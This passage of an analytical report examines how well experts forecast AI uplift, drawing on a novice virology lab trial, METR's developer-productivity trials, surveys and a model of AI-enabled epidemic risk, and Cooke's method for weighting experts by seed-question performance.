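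The superforecasters were nearly right about novices without AI, so their error was mainly about uplift. This makes wrong advice from the models and poor use of them by novices better explanations for the error. Nobody asked the superforecasters to estimate the four parts of the problem separately, so it isn't clear which part they got wrong. Asking for separate estimates in future would take the experts longer, but when a new model appeared, organisers could update the estimate of the information models can provide and keep the estimate of manual skill.

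### What newer models could change

If manual skill was the main obstacle, better models will raise success rates slowly, at least while they communicate mostly in text. The forecasters' median of 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 would then be reasonable. Hong and colleagues suggest that tools such as augmented reality, which could show a beginner what to do during the work, might help more than improved written advice.

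Wrong advice could disappear much faster. 2026 models avoid several of the mistakes that mattered in the trial, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that these models also cope much better with badly written prompts. The second improvement may matter as much as the first, because users need less skill when a model answers poor questions well. A forecaster who blames poor use of the models should therefore also expect newer ones to help more, even if beginners are no better at using them.

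Better advice on this one choice might raise the success rate to roughly 11%, which was also the forecasters' median for 2030. Of the 12 people with AI who assembled the DNA, four completed all three core tasks. If better advice raised the number who assembled the DNA from 12 to 25, and the same third of them completed everything, about eight of 77 people would succeed. This estimate may be too high, because the additional 13 people could be weaker at the other tasks. It may also be too low, because newer models could give better advice on growing cells or producing the virus too. Overall, 7% looks too low for a trial with 2026 models, though nothing here supports the experts' original forecast of 40%.

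Luca Righetti of METR, one of the trial's two senior authors, says a trial may underestimate what a model could do in the real world, partly because users may improve even when the models don't. A trial's results depend on both the model's ability and the participants' ability to use it, and many people may be slow to learn how to use AI well. It can also take other companies months to build tools that make a new model more useful. A trial that starts soon after a model's release will miss both improvements.

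The setting could also make a trial overestimate real-world success. Active Site's participants had a fully equipped laboratory, and nobody was trying to stop them. Righetti says researchers don't yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects, and should investigate this. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

Righetti nevertheless thinks the trial suggests a lower risk from the AI of 2025 than most experts had inferred from benchmarks, and several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat after seeing it. When models scored worse than experts on benchmarks, the results could help rule out danger, but models now outscore experts on most of them. Righetti therefore wants regular trials to check what benchmark scores mean in practice. He thinks the main difficulty is finding people who can run the trials, rather than money,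 since adding another model is fairly simple once the participants are there.

Regular trials would still leave gaps of several months in which companies release models that nobody has tested this way. Righetti considers this tolerable only if misuse is unlikely and the company can tighten a model's safeguards later, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model. Safeguards also take months to develop, so he advises companies to build them before a trial shows they are needed. A trial with novices also can't measure how much AI helps teams of experts design something new. A study of that would need participants who are harder to recruit, and its results would be harder to score.

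## Forecasts of how much time AI saves, checked against trials

Forecasters may have expected too much of Active Site's novices because of something specific to biology or to beginners. A trial in software development helps check both explanations, because its participants were experts doing their normal work and METR collected forecasts of the result.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 16 developers completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, that took about two hours each. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards.

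Before each task, the developer estimated how long it would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether to allow AI. If AI was allowed, the developer could use any AI tool or none. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

METR also described the trial in detail to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and offered them more money for more accurate forecasts. The table shows what each group's average answer implies for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

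| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| **Trial result** | **119** |

Economists, machine-learning experts and the developers all expected AI to save a lot of time, but tasks took 19% longer with it. The machine-learning experts' forecasts were no more accurate than the economists', so knowing about AI didn't help. The developers' forecasts were closest, perhaps because they knew the projects.

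The wording of the question may have inflated the experts' forecasts a little. METR asked how many times faster the work would be and converted the answers into time saved. Suppose an expert thinks AI is equally likely to double a developer's speed or to leave it unchanged. The expert would answer with the average, 1.5 times as fast, which converts to a 33% time saving. But the average of the two possible savings, 50% and zero, is only 25%.

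These developers were experienced and used AI tools from early 2025. Becker and colleagues note that earlier studies tended to find larger gains for less experienced workers. The slowdown is therefore poor evidence of how much AI helps beginners, and it can't show how current models affect anyone's work. It is much better evidence of how accurate forecasters are, because the developers were predicting their own work and their error can't have come from misjudging beginners.

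METR examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their code so well that AI helped them little, and the tools worked poorly on large projects and with unwritten requirements. The tools were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. The fifth cause was that developers overestimated how much AI would help. They were free to work without it, so more accurate expectations might have prevented some of the slowdown.

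### Right about the tasks, wrong about AI

The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it, so the forecasts accounted for about 41% and 35% of the variation in actual times.

Forecasts can put tasks in the right order and still be far off, as in the exam and control-room studies. Suppose a developer knows that three tasks would take 50, 100 and 200 minutes without AI. The developer expects AI to cut each time by 24%, and so forecasts 38, 76 and 152 minutes. If AI instead adds 19%, the tasks take about 60, 119 and 238 minutes, and each forecast is 36% too low. This error matters more for estimating uplift than the errors in those studies, because the developers were wrong about the effect of AI itself.

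### How firm the slowdown is

METR's estimate of a 19% slowdown has a 95% interval of 1.6% to 39.0%. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reproduces both the estimate and the interval exactly from METR's public data, and shows that other reasonable summaries of the same 246 tasks give different headline results.

| Summary | Adjusted for forecast difficulty | Not adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Typical proportional change (geometric mean) | 19% longer | 23% longer |
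| Change in average hours per task | 24% longer | 34% longer |

The rows differ because the typical proportional change in time per task can differ from the change in total time. For example, two tasks might each take an hour without AI, but half an hour and two hours with it. The halving and the doubling cancel out, so the typical proportional change is zero, but the total rises from two hours to two and a half, or by 25%. In METR's data, times were more spread out with AI, so total hours rose by more than the typical change. The columns differ because the tasks with AI happened to be somewhat harder. Developers had expected them to take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 for the others.

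A forecaster who doesn't know which summary the organisers will use could therefore be right on one and wrong on another. This mattered little here because every summary shows a slowdown and every forecast was for a large saving. Lijo also calculated an interval for the slowdown with a method better suited to a sample of only 16 developers. It runs from −0.2% to 41.6%, which barely includes no effect and is far from the 24% saving the developers expected.

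The average also doesn't show how often AI helped. The developers did each task once, either with AI or without it, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo calculates from the data that AI may have helped on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%, so the developers may have been right that AI saved them time on many individual tasks.

It is less certain that a similar trial would find a slowdown. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on LessWrong, assumes that results vary between repeats as much as they do in medical and economic trials. On that assumption, a repeat could find that developers take between 55% less time and 193% more time with AI, and the probability of a slowdown is between 66% and 79%. The forecasters were clearly wrong about this trial but may have been less wrong about experienced developers in general.

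### Using AI doesn't correct the estimates

After the trial, the developers believed AI had cut their time by 20%, almost as much as they had predicted. They had never done the same task both with and without AI, so they had no times to compare. Some also said AI made the work easier, and they may have mistaken that for working faster.

People make a similar mistake about everyday tasks. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,691 participants in total. The tasks took less than five minutes and included simple arithmetic and naming five Olympic medallists. In one experiment, some participants predicted how long the tasks would take, and others did them either alone or with an AI chatbot.

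| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

The participants were nearly right about how long people needed without AI, but people with AI took twice as long as the participants predicted. The superforecasters made the same kind of error about Active Site's trial. Their forecasts were close for novices without AI and much too optimistic for novices with it.

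Much of the error seems to come from overlooking the work of using a chatbot. Writing the prompts alone took an average of 49 seconds, more than the participants had predicted for the whole task with AI. On the easier tasks, AI made people 10 seconds slower. The participants were less optimistic about help from another person, which they expected to save only about 11 seconds.

In another experiment, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks with AI or alone, then let them choose whether to use AI for later tasks. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for the others. They were also more inclined to believe that AI was faster, so a short experience of it made their judgement worse.

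Even when AI saves time, users may not know how much. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) cites a study of 252 physicians whose AI software listened to consultations and drafted their notes. Greater use of the software was associated with modest time savings, and 86.5% of the physicians thought they were spending less time on notes. But there was no clear relationship between whether a physician perceived a saving and whether the records showed one.

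Active Site's trial is an exception, because participants with AI became less convinced over the weeks that it helped. They could see when an experiment failed, but a developer who finishes a task with AI can't see how long it would have taken without it. Experts who use AI every day may therefore know a lot about where it fails and still be poor judges of how much time it saves.

### Later trials and newer models

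METR began another trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

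METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because AI had become too useful for developers to give up. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Leaving out such tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference and two that AI would shorten from 10 hours to one. AI would halve the total from 36 hours to 18. If the developer submits only the eight short tasks, the trial will show no effect.

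The original developers forecast that AI would save 24% of their time. That was badly wrong for early 2025 but falls within the later interval for those who returned, so it may have been a better forecast for the end of the year than for the start. Developers also seem to have had some idea of where AI would help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of the later data by the blogger TFD (2026), estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

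Much of the evidence on the models of 2026 is indirect. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR doubts that the effect is so large. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that researchers at Anthropic are probably more than twice as productive with coding agents. He bases this estimate on an economic model and Anthropic's report that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as before AI.

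METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot designed so that no one had to work without AI. Participants had eight hours to make the same AI training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times.

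Because everyone worked on the same task, nobody could hold back the tasks on which AI helps most. But the pilot compares two models with each other, not with working without AI. Fable 5 would make people 1.8 times as fast as they would be unaided if Opus 4.6 made no difference, and about 2.7 times as fast if Opus 4.6 made them 1.5 times as fast. The pilot also covers only one task, on which an AI model can easily measure its own progress.

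A better model may make less difference in ordinary work than benchmark scores suggest. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) uses the US government's suspension of Fable 5 from June 12 to July 1, 2026, as a natural experiment. It compares how often projects accepted code changes from Fable 5's users before, during and after the suspension, with developers who had never used the model as a control group. The strongest model still available, Opus 4.8, scored 10.8 points lower than Fable 5 on a coding benchmark, but the study concludes that the higher-scoring model did not get more work done.

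The two results may not conflict. Opus 4.8 is newer than the model in METR's pilot, so the gap between the models was probably smaller. Developers with a better model may also attempt harder changes, so projects could accept the same share of changes even though the developers achieve more. Someone forecasting the effect of a new model therefore needs to know whether people will do a fixed task or choose their own.

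### Whether the errors run in one direction

People sometimes underestimate how much time AI saves. In a trial that Peng and colleagues published in 2023, freelance programmers wrote a simple web server, and those with the AI coding assistant GitHub Copilot took 56% less time. According to Lobentanzer, participants estimated their productivity gain at only about 35%. If they meant they got 35% more done per hour, that equals 26% less time, so they underestimated the benefit by even more.

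Lobentanzer attributes the difference from METR's first trial to the complexity of the work. Writing the web server was a small, self-contained task, and Becker and colleagues point out that similar programs were probably common in the model's training data. METR's developers worked on large projects and had far more knowledge of them than was available to the AI. But complexity can't be the whole explanation, because Yu and colleagues' tasks were even simpler, yet people overestimated the benefit. Those tasks were so short that writing a prompt used up most of the time AI could have saved.

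The estimates varied much less than the results. In these three studies, people predicted or reported time savings of about 20% to 56%, while the measured effect ranged from 56% less time to 19% more. They may have relied on a general impression that AI saves a fair amount of time, without adjusting it enough for the task. If so, they will tend to overestimate the time AI saves where it helps little and underestimate it where it helps a lot.

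Overestimates are more common than underestimates in this evidence, but there are too few studies to say by how much in general. Organisers can't correct a panel's answers by shrinking them all by the same amount, since that would have made the Copilot estimates worse. Experts who have learned from the slowdown of early 2025 to expect little from AI could also now underestimate its effect, as Active Site's forecasters may have done when they lowered their median for a 2026 repeat to 7%.

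## Expert estimates of what novice uplift means for epidemic risk

An uplift trial measures how many people can do a task with and without AI. Anyone deciding whether to release a model also wants to know how much the model raises the risk of a disaster, which depends on things no such trial measures. For an epidemic, these include how many people would try to cause one, whether suppliers or the police would stop them, whether the virus would spread, and how many people it would kill.

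In a made-up example, AI raises the share of people who could make a dangerous virus from 5% to 25% in a group of one million, or from 50,000 people to 250,000. If one in ten million of those capable people tries each year, the yearly chance of an attempt rises from 0.5% to 2.5%. If only one in a billion tries, it rises from 0.005% to 0.025%. The uplift is fivefold in both cases, but the added risk is 100 times as large in the first.

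No experiment can measure how many people would try to cause an epidemic, and past attempts are too rare to give a reliable rate. Researchers therefore have to rely on judgement to estimate this number, even when they have a good trial of how much AI models help novices.

### The 2025 survey

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025. Respondents estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again for each of 13 scenarios in which AI models had shown a particular ability by early 2026.

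The table gives some of the experts' median estimates, from the study and its summary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The superforecasters gave similar estimates for the AI abilities.

| What the experts had to assume | Median risk for the year |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
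| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their best models proprietary and protect them against attempts to bypass their restrictions, and the law would require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. If the annual risk stayed constant, 0.3% would mean a 3% chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years, and 1.5% would mean a 14% chance.

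Oddly, the second row of the table has a higher figure (1.5%) than the third (1.25%). The third row should be more alarming, because it assumes that half of non-experts have actually gained the ability. A model can do well on a written test and still help few novices in a laboratory, as Active Site later found. The difference could easily be due to chance in a panel of 46, but figures this close suggest that many experts took a high test score to mean that novices would succeed, and so overlooked the inference gap.

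### A condition that had nearly come true

Most of the experts expected AI to reach the abilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040, and the median respondent thought AI would not match the top virologists before 2030. In April 2025, two months after the survey closed, SecureBio and the institute found that OpenAI's o3 already matched them. According to an article on the website Wish Pittsburgh, SecureBio had been testing models for this ability during the survey without the respondents' knowledge.

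This matters for the 0.3% too, because an estimate with no conditions attached still depends on how likely the forecaster thinks each condition is. Suppose one expert's answers matched the medians. If $q$ is the probability that this expert gave to AI passing the test in time, and $r$ is the risk if it didn't, then

$$0.3\% = q \times 1.5\% + (1-q) \times r.$$

Since $r$ can't be negative, $q$ can't be more than 20%. If $q$ was 10%, $r$ would be about 0.17%, and the expert's estimate would have been low partly because they expected AI to advance slowly. When o3 passed the test, $q$ became 100%, and the expert should have raised the estimate to 1.5%.

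Forecasters don't seem to have done so. In the summer of 2025, the 77 people who forecast the result of Active Site's trial answered an almost identical question about 2028, and their median was again 0.3%. The two panels may have held different views to begin with, and some people may not have heard about o3. Others may have decided, after a model passed the test, that passing mattered less than they had thought. The 1.5% poorly predicted what forecasters would believe once the condition was met.

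### Learning about a capability and causing a risk

A conditional forecast is an estimate of how likely one event is if another happens. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of asking how a Democratic victory in the next US election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Voters might turn to the Democrats because the economy was already weakening. A crash would then be more likely if the Democrats won, even if their victory did nothing to cause it.

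The same problem affects the survey. A forecaster who learns that AI has matched top virologists also learns that AI is advancing quickly, and may expect the models of 2028 to have other, more dangerous abilities. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of fast progress, with a 1.1% risk of an epidemic, and an 80% chance of slow progress, with a 0.1% risk. The forecaster's overall estimate is then 0.3%. If models pass the test only when progress is fast, learning that one has passed should raise the estimate to 1.1%. But if all the extra risk comes from other abilities, withholding the model that passed would not lower the risk.

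Early warning requires an estimate of epidemic risk if we learn that a model has the ability, but someone deciding whether to restrict the model needs to know how much lower the risk would be if the model lacked the ability and everything else were the same.

The estimate for safeguards is also ambiguous. Governments that require DNA screening may be more careful about biology in general, which would make the law look more effective than it is. Or they may pass the law only after a frightening attack, which would make it look less effective. If experts took the question to be about the effect of the safeguards themselves, the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% is a strong argument for adopting them. Organisers could encourage this reading by asking experts to compare two worlds that differ only in their safeguards.

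### Righetti's model

An alternative is to estimate each step between AI and an epidemic and multiply the results, as SaferAI did for cyberattacks. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, does this for one kind of attack, in which an individual or a very small group deliberately causes an epidemic with an engineered virus. Righetti, who was later a senior author of Active Site's trial, wrote the report for GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI governance. The model has six inputs:

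$$\text{annual deaths} = A \times L \times O \times R \times E \times D.$$

- $A$ is the number of people with enough money to try, divided by level of education.
- $L$ is the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory.
- $O$ is the share of those who could also overcome practical obstacles, such as avoiding detection.
- $R$ is the share of those who would try in a given year.
- $E$ is the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths.
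- $D$ is the number of deaths in such an epidemic.

Righetti estimated the inputs from published research, interviews, past cases of terrorism, answers to the 2025 survey, and reference classes, which are sets of comparable events with a known frequency. For example, natural epidemics give some idea of how many people a deliberate epidemic might kill.

The main scenario assumes that AI raises the share of people with a science or engineering degree who can make influenza virus in a three-month trial by 10 percentage points, and that it helps them plan an attack well enough to satisfy a panel of security experts. The models of mid-2025 probably fell well short of the assumed laboratory gain. In Active Site's trial, the upper end of the interval for the gain was only 6.9 points, and the tasks were probably easier. Newer models give better advice, however.

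| | Without this AI | With this AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out such an attack | 89,000 | 981,000 | 11 times |
| Chance of an epidemic each year | 0.15% | 1.05% | 7 times |
| Deaths if there is an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | None |
| Expected deaths each year | 2,000 | 14,000 | 7 times |

The risk grows proportionally less than the number of capable people because most of the additional people aren't trained biologists, the group Righetti thinks is most likely to try. Dividing the number of capable people by the yearly chance of an epidemic gives one epidemic a year for every 59 million capable people without this AI and one for every 93 million with it.

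The last row isn't exactly the product of the two above it. A 0.15% chance of 2.5 million deaths is 3,750 expected deaths a year, but the table lists 2,000. The figures differ because 2.5 million is an average, raised by a small chance of extremely deadly epidemics, while the totals are medians of many simulations.

The choice between the median and the mean greatly affects the result. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths a year at about $100 billion, but the mean is usually the right figure for weighing costs against benefits. Without AI, 90% of the simulations gave between 146 and 35,000 deaths a year. If the results follow a log-normal distribution, a common shape for skewed quantities, that range implies a mean about four times the median.

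The intervals for the yearly chance of an epidemic are also wide, at 0.02% to 1.4% without this AI and 0.15% to 12.75% with it. Much of the uncertainty is about things common to both cases, such as how many people want to cause an epidemic, so the overlap between the intervals doesn't mean that AI might make no difference.

### Why the number who would try is a guess

Righetti considers $R$ especially hard to estimate. Reference classes such as attempts to assassinate US presidents show how rare some kinds of violence are, but someone still has to judge how much rarer this kind is. Public records also omit plots that police stopped quietly or that people abandoned. They show about 0.3 incidents a year in the US involving the poison ricin, while some experts told Righetti that the true rate of attempts was above 10. If public records understated $R$ by the same factor of more than 30, a model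 based on them would understate the final risk by that factor too.

Righetti gave the 2025 survey less weight than the reference classes. Some respondents' estimates of how many people would try were so high that Righetti thought they had probably misread the question.

AI could also lead more people to attempt an attack, because an attack is more attractive when it is more likely to work. In the main scenario, Righetti doubles $R$ for everyone except trained biologists. In separate simulations, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when only the laboratory success rate of science and engineering graduates was raised, to 10%, and below 33,000 when only their $R$ was raised, to one in a million. Raising both pushed expected deaths above 100,000 a year. An uplift trial could measure the change in success but not in people's willingness to try.

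Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.1% a year without this AI and 0.6% with it, somewhat below Righetti's figures. This is only weak confirmation, because the reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning in a draft before they answered and may have stayed close to it. Even so, some reviewers gave ranges for the same input that didn't overlap.

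The reviewers became less certain with each step from the laboratory to the outcome. Their ranges typically spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths. One reviewer wrote, "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

Righetti's 0.15% is close to the survey's 0.3%. Righetti made the estimate without knowing the survey's figure, but used other answers from the same survey as evidence for the inputs, so the two aren't fully independent. Righetti's estimate covers only deliberate attacks by individuals and very small groups and includes epidemics with as few as 10,000 deaths, whereas the survey's figure covers any human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

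### How the laboratory trial changed the forecasts

After learning the result of Active Site's trial, its forecasters re-estimated the epidemic risk for 2028. Parry and colleagues report that of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

This change seems small given that the forecasters had expected 27% of novices with AI to succeed and learned that 5.2% did. It may be small because the question also covered laboratory accidents and attacks by trained scientists, and because the models of 2028 will be much better than those in the trial. The forecasters lowered their estimates of novices' chances of completing a full virus-making protocol much more than their estimates of epidemic risk, which fits this explanation.

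The trial may not account for the whole change. The forecasters had also seen one another's answers, and their estimates moved closer together. Some may have raised their estimates only because they had started far below the rest.

The 15 people who had forecast the trial best gave a lower median risk than the whole panel, 0.18% before the result and 0.10% after it. Their success is not a strong reason to trust these estimates more, because the trial's result favoured people who tend to give low numbers. That tendency would also lower their estimates of epidemic risk, whether or not the risk is low.

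### Answers to results that don't exist yet

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to estimate the risk given different hypothetical results from a 2026 repeat of the trial with newer models. If 5% of novices with AI succeeded, the median estimate was 0.3%. If 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, a fivefold uplift, the median was 0.7%, a little more than double. If half the participants succeeded, it was 1.3%.

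A straight line fits these three medians well. If $s$ is the percentage of novices who succeed,

$$\text{risk} \approx 0.2\% + 0.022\% \times s.$$

On this reading, a risk of about 0.2% has nothing to do with novices, and only the remainder grows in proportion to their success. This would explain why a fivefold uplift only doubles the total. Three medians are too few to establish such a rule, but it gives a rough idea of what the forecasters' predictions imply. They expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat, which corresponds to a risk of about 0.35%. A 40% success rate, which the experts had predicted for 2025, corresponds to about 1.1%.

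Risk rises more steeply with uplift in Righetti's model, where a gain of 10 percentage points increases risk sevenfold. This is partly because Righetti assumes that about 1% of science and engineering graduates could make influenza virus without this AI, so a gain of 10 points is an elevenfold uplift. The model also leaves out accidents and state programmes, which novice uplift would not affect, and includes help with planning and a greater willingness to try.

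The forecasters' answers are also conditional forecasts. If 25% of novices succeeded in a trial, that would show that AI had improved faster than most of the forecasters expected, so part of the rise from 0.3% to 0.7% may reflect what they would then expect of 2028 models. A company therefore couldn't assume that withholding the tested model would bring the risk back to 0.3%.

### What the median of 0.3% hides

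In the first survey of the 77 forecasters, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, or from one such outbreak in 20,000 years to one in 100 years. About a quarter of the forecasters gave estimates at least 60 times lower than the median, and about another quarter were more than three times higher.

Suppose five forecasters answer 0.001%, 0.005%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%. The median is 0.3%, but the mean is about 1.3%. If the two highest answers rose to 10% and 20%, the mean would rise to about 6%, but the median would stay the same. If only the middle answer changed, from 0.3% to 0.2%, the median would fall by a third. A panel's median can therefore hide a large change in opinion or exaggerate a small one, so organisers should publish the whole spread of answers.

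It will take a very long time to learn from events who is right. If the true risk is 0.3% a year, there is a 97% chance of no such epidemic in ten years, and if it is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%. Ten years without one would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower estimate. It would take almost 250 such years for the evidence to favour that estimate by 20 to 1, even if the risk stayed constant.

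AI forecasters can keep the estimates up to date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard on which several leading models estimate biological and other catastrophic risks every week, including how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. Surveys that take months can't be updated this often, and the institute's own 2025 study became outdated when o3 came out. Alexander reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges.

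## Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Parry and colleagues took the median of 77 forecasts, so each virologist's answer counted as much as each superforecaster's. An organiser who knew in advance which people were likely to be right could have given them more weight. The best-known way to identify such people is the mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model. Experts first answer seed questions from their own field, and the analyst then weights their other estimates by how well they did.

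*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food poisoning that asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. Few people would know that number, but someone who understands the subject should be able to give a sensible range.

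### How the classical model scores experts

For each seed question, the expert gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the range of possible answers into four parts. If the expert is well calibrated, then over many questions about 5% of the true answers should fall in the bottom part, 45% in each of the two middle parts and 5% in the top part.

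The calibration score measures how far the actual shares are from these. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the calculation. If $N$ is the number of seed questions, $s_k$ the share of true answers in part $k$ and $p_k$ the expected share, the analyst calculates

$$T = 2N\sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}.$$

$T$ is zero when the shares match and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the p-value of a chi-square test with three degrees of freedom, which is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a $T$ at least this large by chance. Scores closer to 1 are better, and a score near 0 means that chance is unlikely to explain the mismatch.

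Calibration alone would favour experts who give very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which is higher for narrower ones. The analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's values and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. If $r_k$ is the share of this interval that part $k$ covers, the information score for one question is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_k},$$

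and the analyst averages it over all the questions. An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. To choose the cut-off, the analyst treats the combined panel as one more expert and finds the cut-off that gives it the highest product of the two scores on the seed questions.

### Two experts and ten questions

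Suppose Ann and Bob each answer ten seed questions. Ann's values are typically as spread out as 10, 30 and 60 on an interval from 0 to 100, and Bob's as 20, 30 and 40. Ann's information score is then

$$0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.1}+0.45\ln\frac{0.45}{0.2}+0.45\ln\frac{0.45}{0.3}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.4}\approx 0.41.$$

| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| True answers below the lowest value | 1 | 4 |
| Between the lowest and middle values | 4 | 3 |
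| Between the middle and highest values | 5 | 2 |
| Above the highest value | 0 | 1 |
| $T$ | 1.50 | 12.35 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.006 |
| Information score | 0.41 | 1.16 |
| Product | 0.28 | 0.007 |
| Weight without a cut-off | 97% | 3% |

Bob's 90% ranges missed half the answers, mostly because he guessed too high. His information score is almost three times Ann's, but Ann's calibration score is over 100 times his, so Ann gets nearly all the weight. If Ann then estimates that 20% of novices will succeed with AI and Bob estimates 50%, the panel's estimate is 35% with equal weights and 21% with these weights. Any calibration cut-off between 0.006 and 0.68 excludes Bob, which makes the panel's estimate the same as Ann's.

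Bob is not unusually bad. Calleo recalculated the scores of 453 experts from 45 published studies, and 75% of them scored below 0.05.

Small changes in the answers can have a large effect on the weights. If one of the four answers below Bob's lowest value had been slightly above it, Bob's calibration score would have been 0.047 instead of 0.006, and Bob's weight would have been 16% instead of 3%. Ten questions are enough to distinguish Ann from Bob but too few to set their weights precisely.

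### Whether the weights improve the estimates

Performance weights almost always beat equal weights on the seed questions themselves. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) found this in 32 of 33 studies carried out since 2006. This is weak evidence, because the analyst chose the weights to do well on those same questions. Early comparisons also judged the results by the product of calibration and information, which is the measure that sets the weights (*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, 2022).

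In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) tested the method on questions not used to set the weights. Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable to performance weights would occur about 21% of the time.

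In *Response to discussants* (2008), Cooke replied that this test is biased against performance weights, because removing a question takes weight away from the experts who answered it well. Colson and Cooke illustrate the problem with a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80%, and another puts it at 20%. They have equal weight, so their combined estimate is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight, and the combined chance of tails falls to 32%. The analyst then tests this combination on the tail that was removed. Likewise, when the analyst removes a head, the combination tested on it gives heads a 32% chance.

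Cooke instead split the seed questions of 13 larger studies in half, set the weights on each half and tested them on the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. If the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, they would win at least 20 about 0.5% of the time. (Cooke gives 0.12%, which is the chance of winning at least 21.)

Colson and Cooke ran a more thorough test on their 33 studies. For a study with ten seed questions, they used eight to set the weights and the other two to test them, and repeated this for all 45 possible pairs. Performance weights did better in 26 studies, which would happen by chance about 0.1% of the time. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

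Performance weights did better because they gave narrower ranges, though, not because they were better calibrated. In the 49 studies, the average calibration score on the test questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. A perfectly calibrated panel would average 0.5, so the loss is modest. Colson and Cooke found that performance weights roughly doubled the information score, which corresponds to ranges about half as wide. Whether narrower ranges justify the loss in calibration depends on the decision. A company that wants to know whether a model could plausibly be dangerous may prefer a wide range that is a little more likely to contain the truth.

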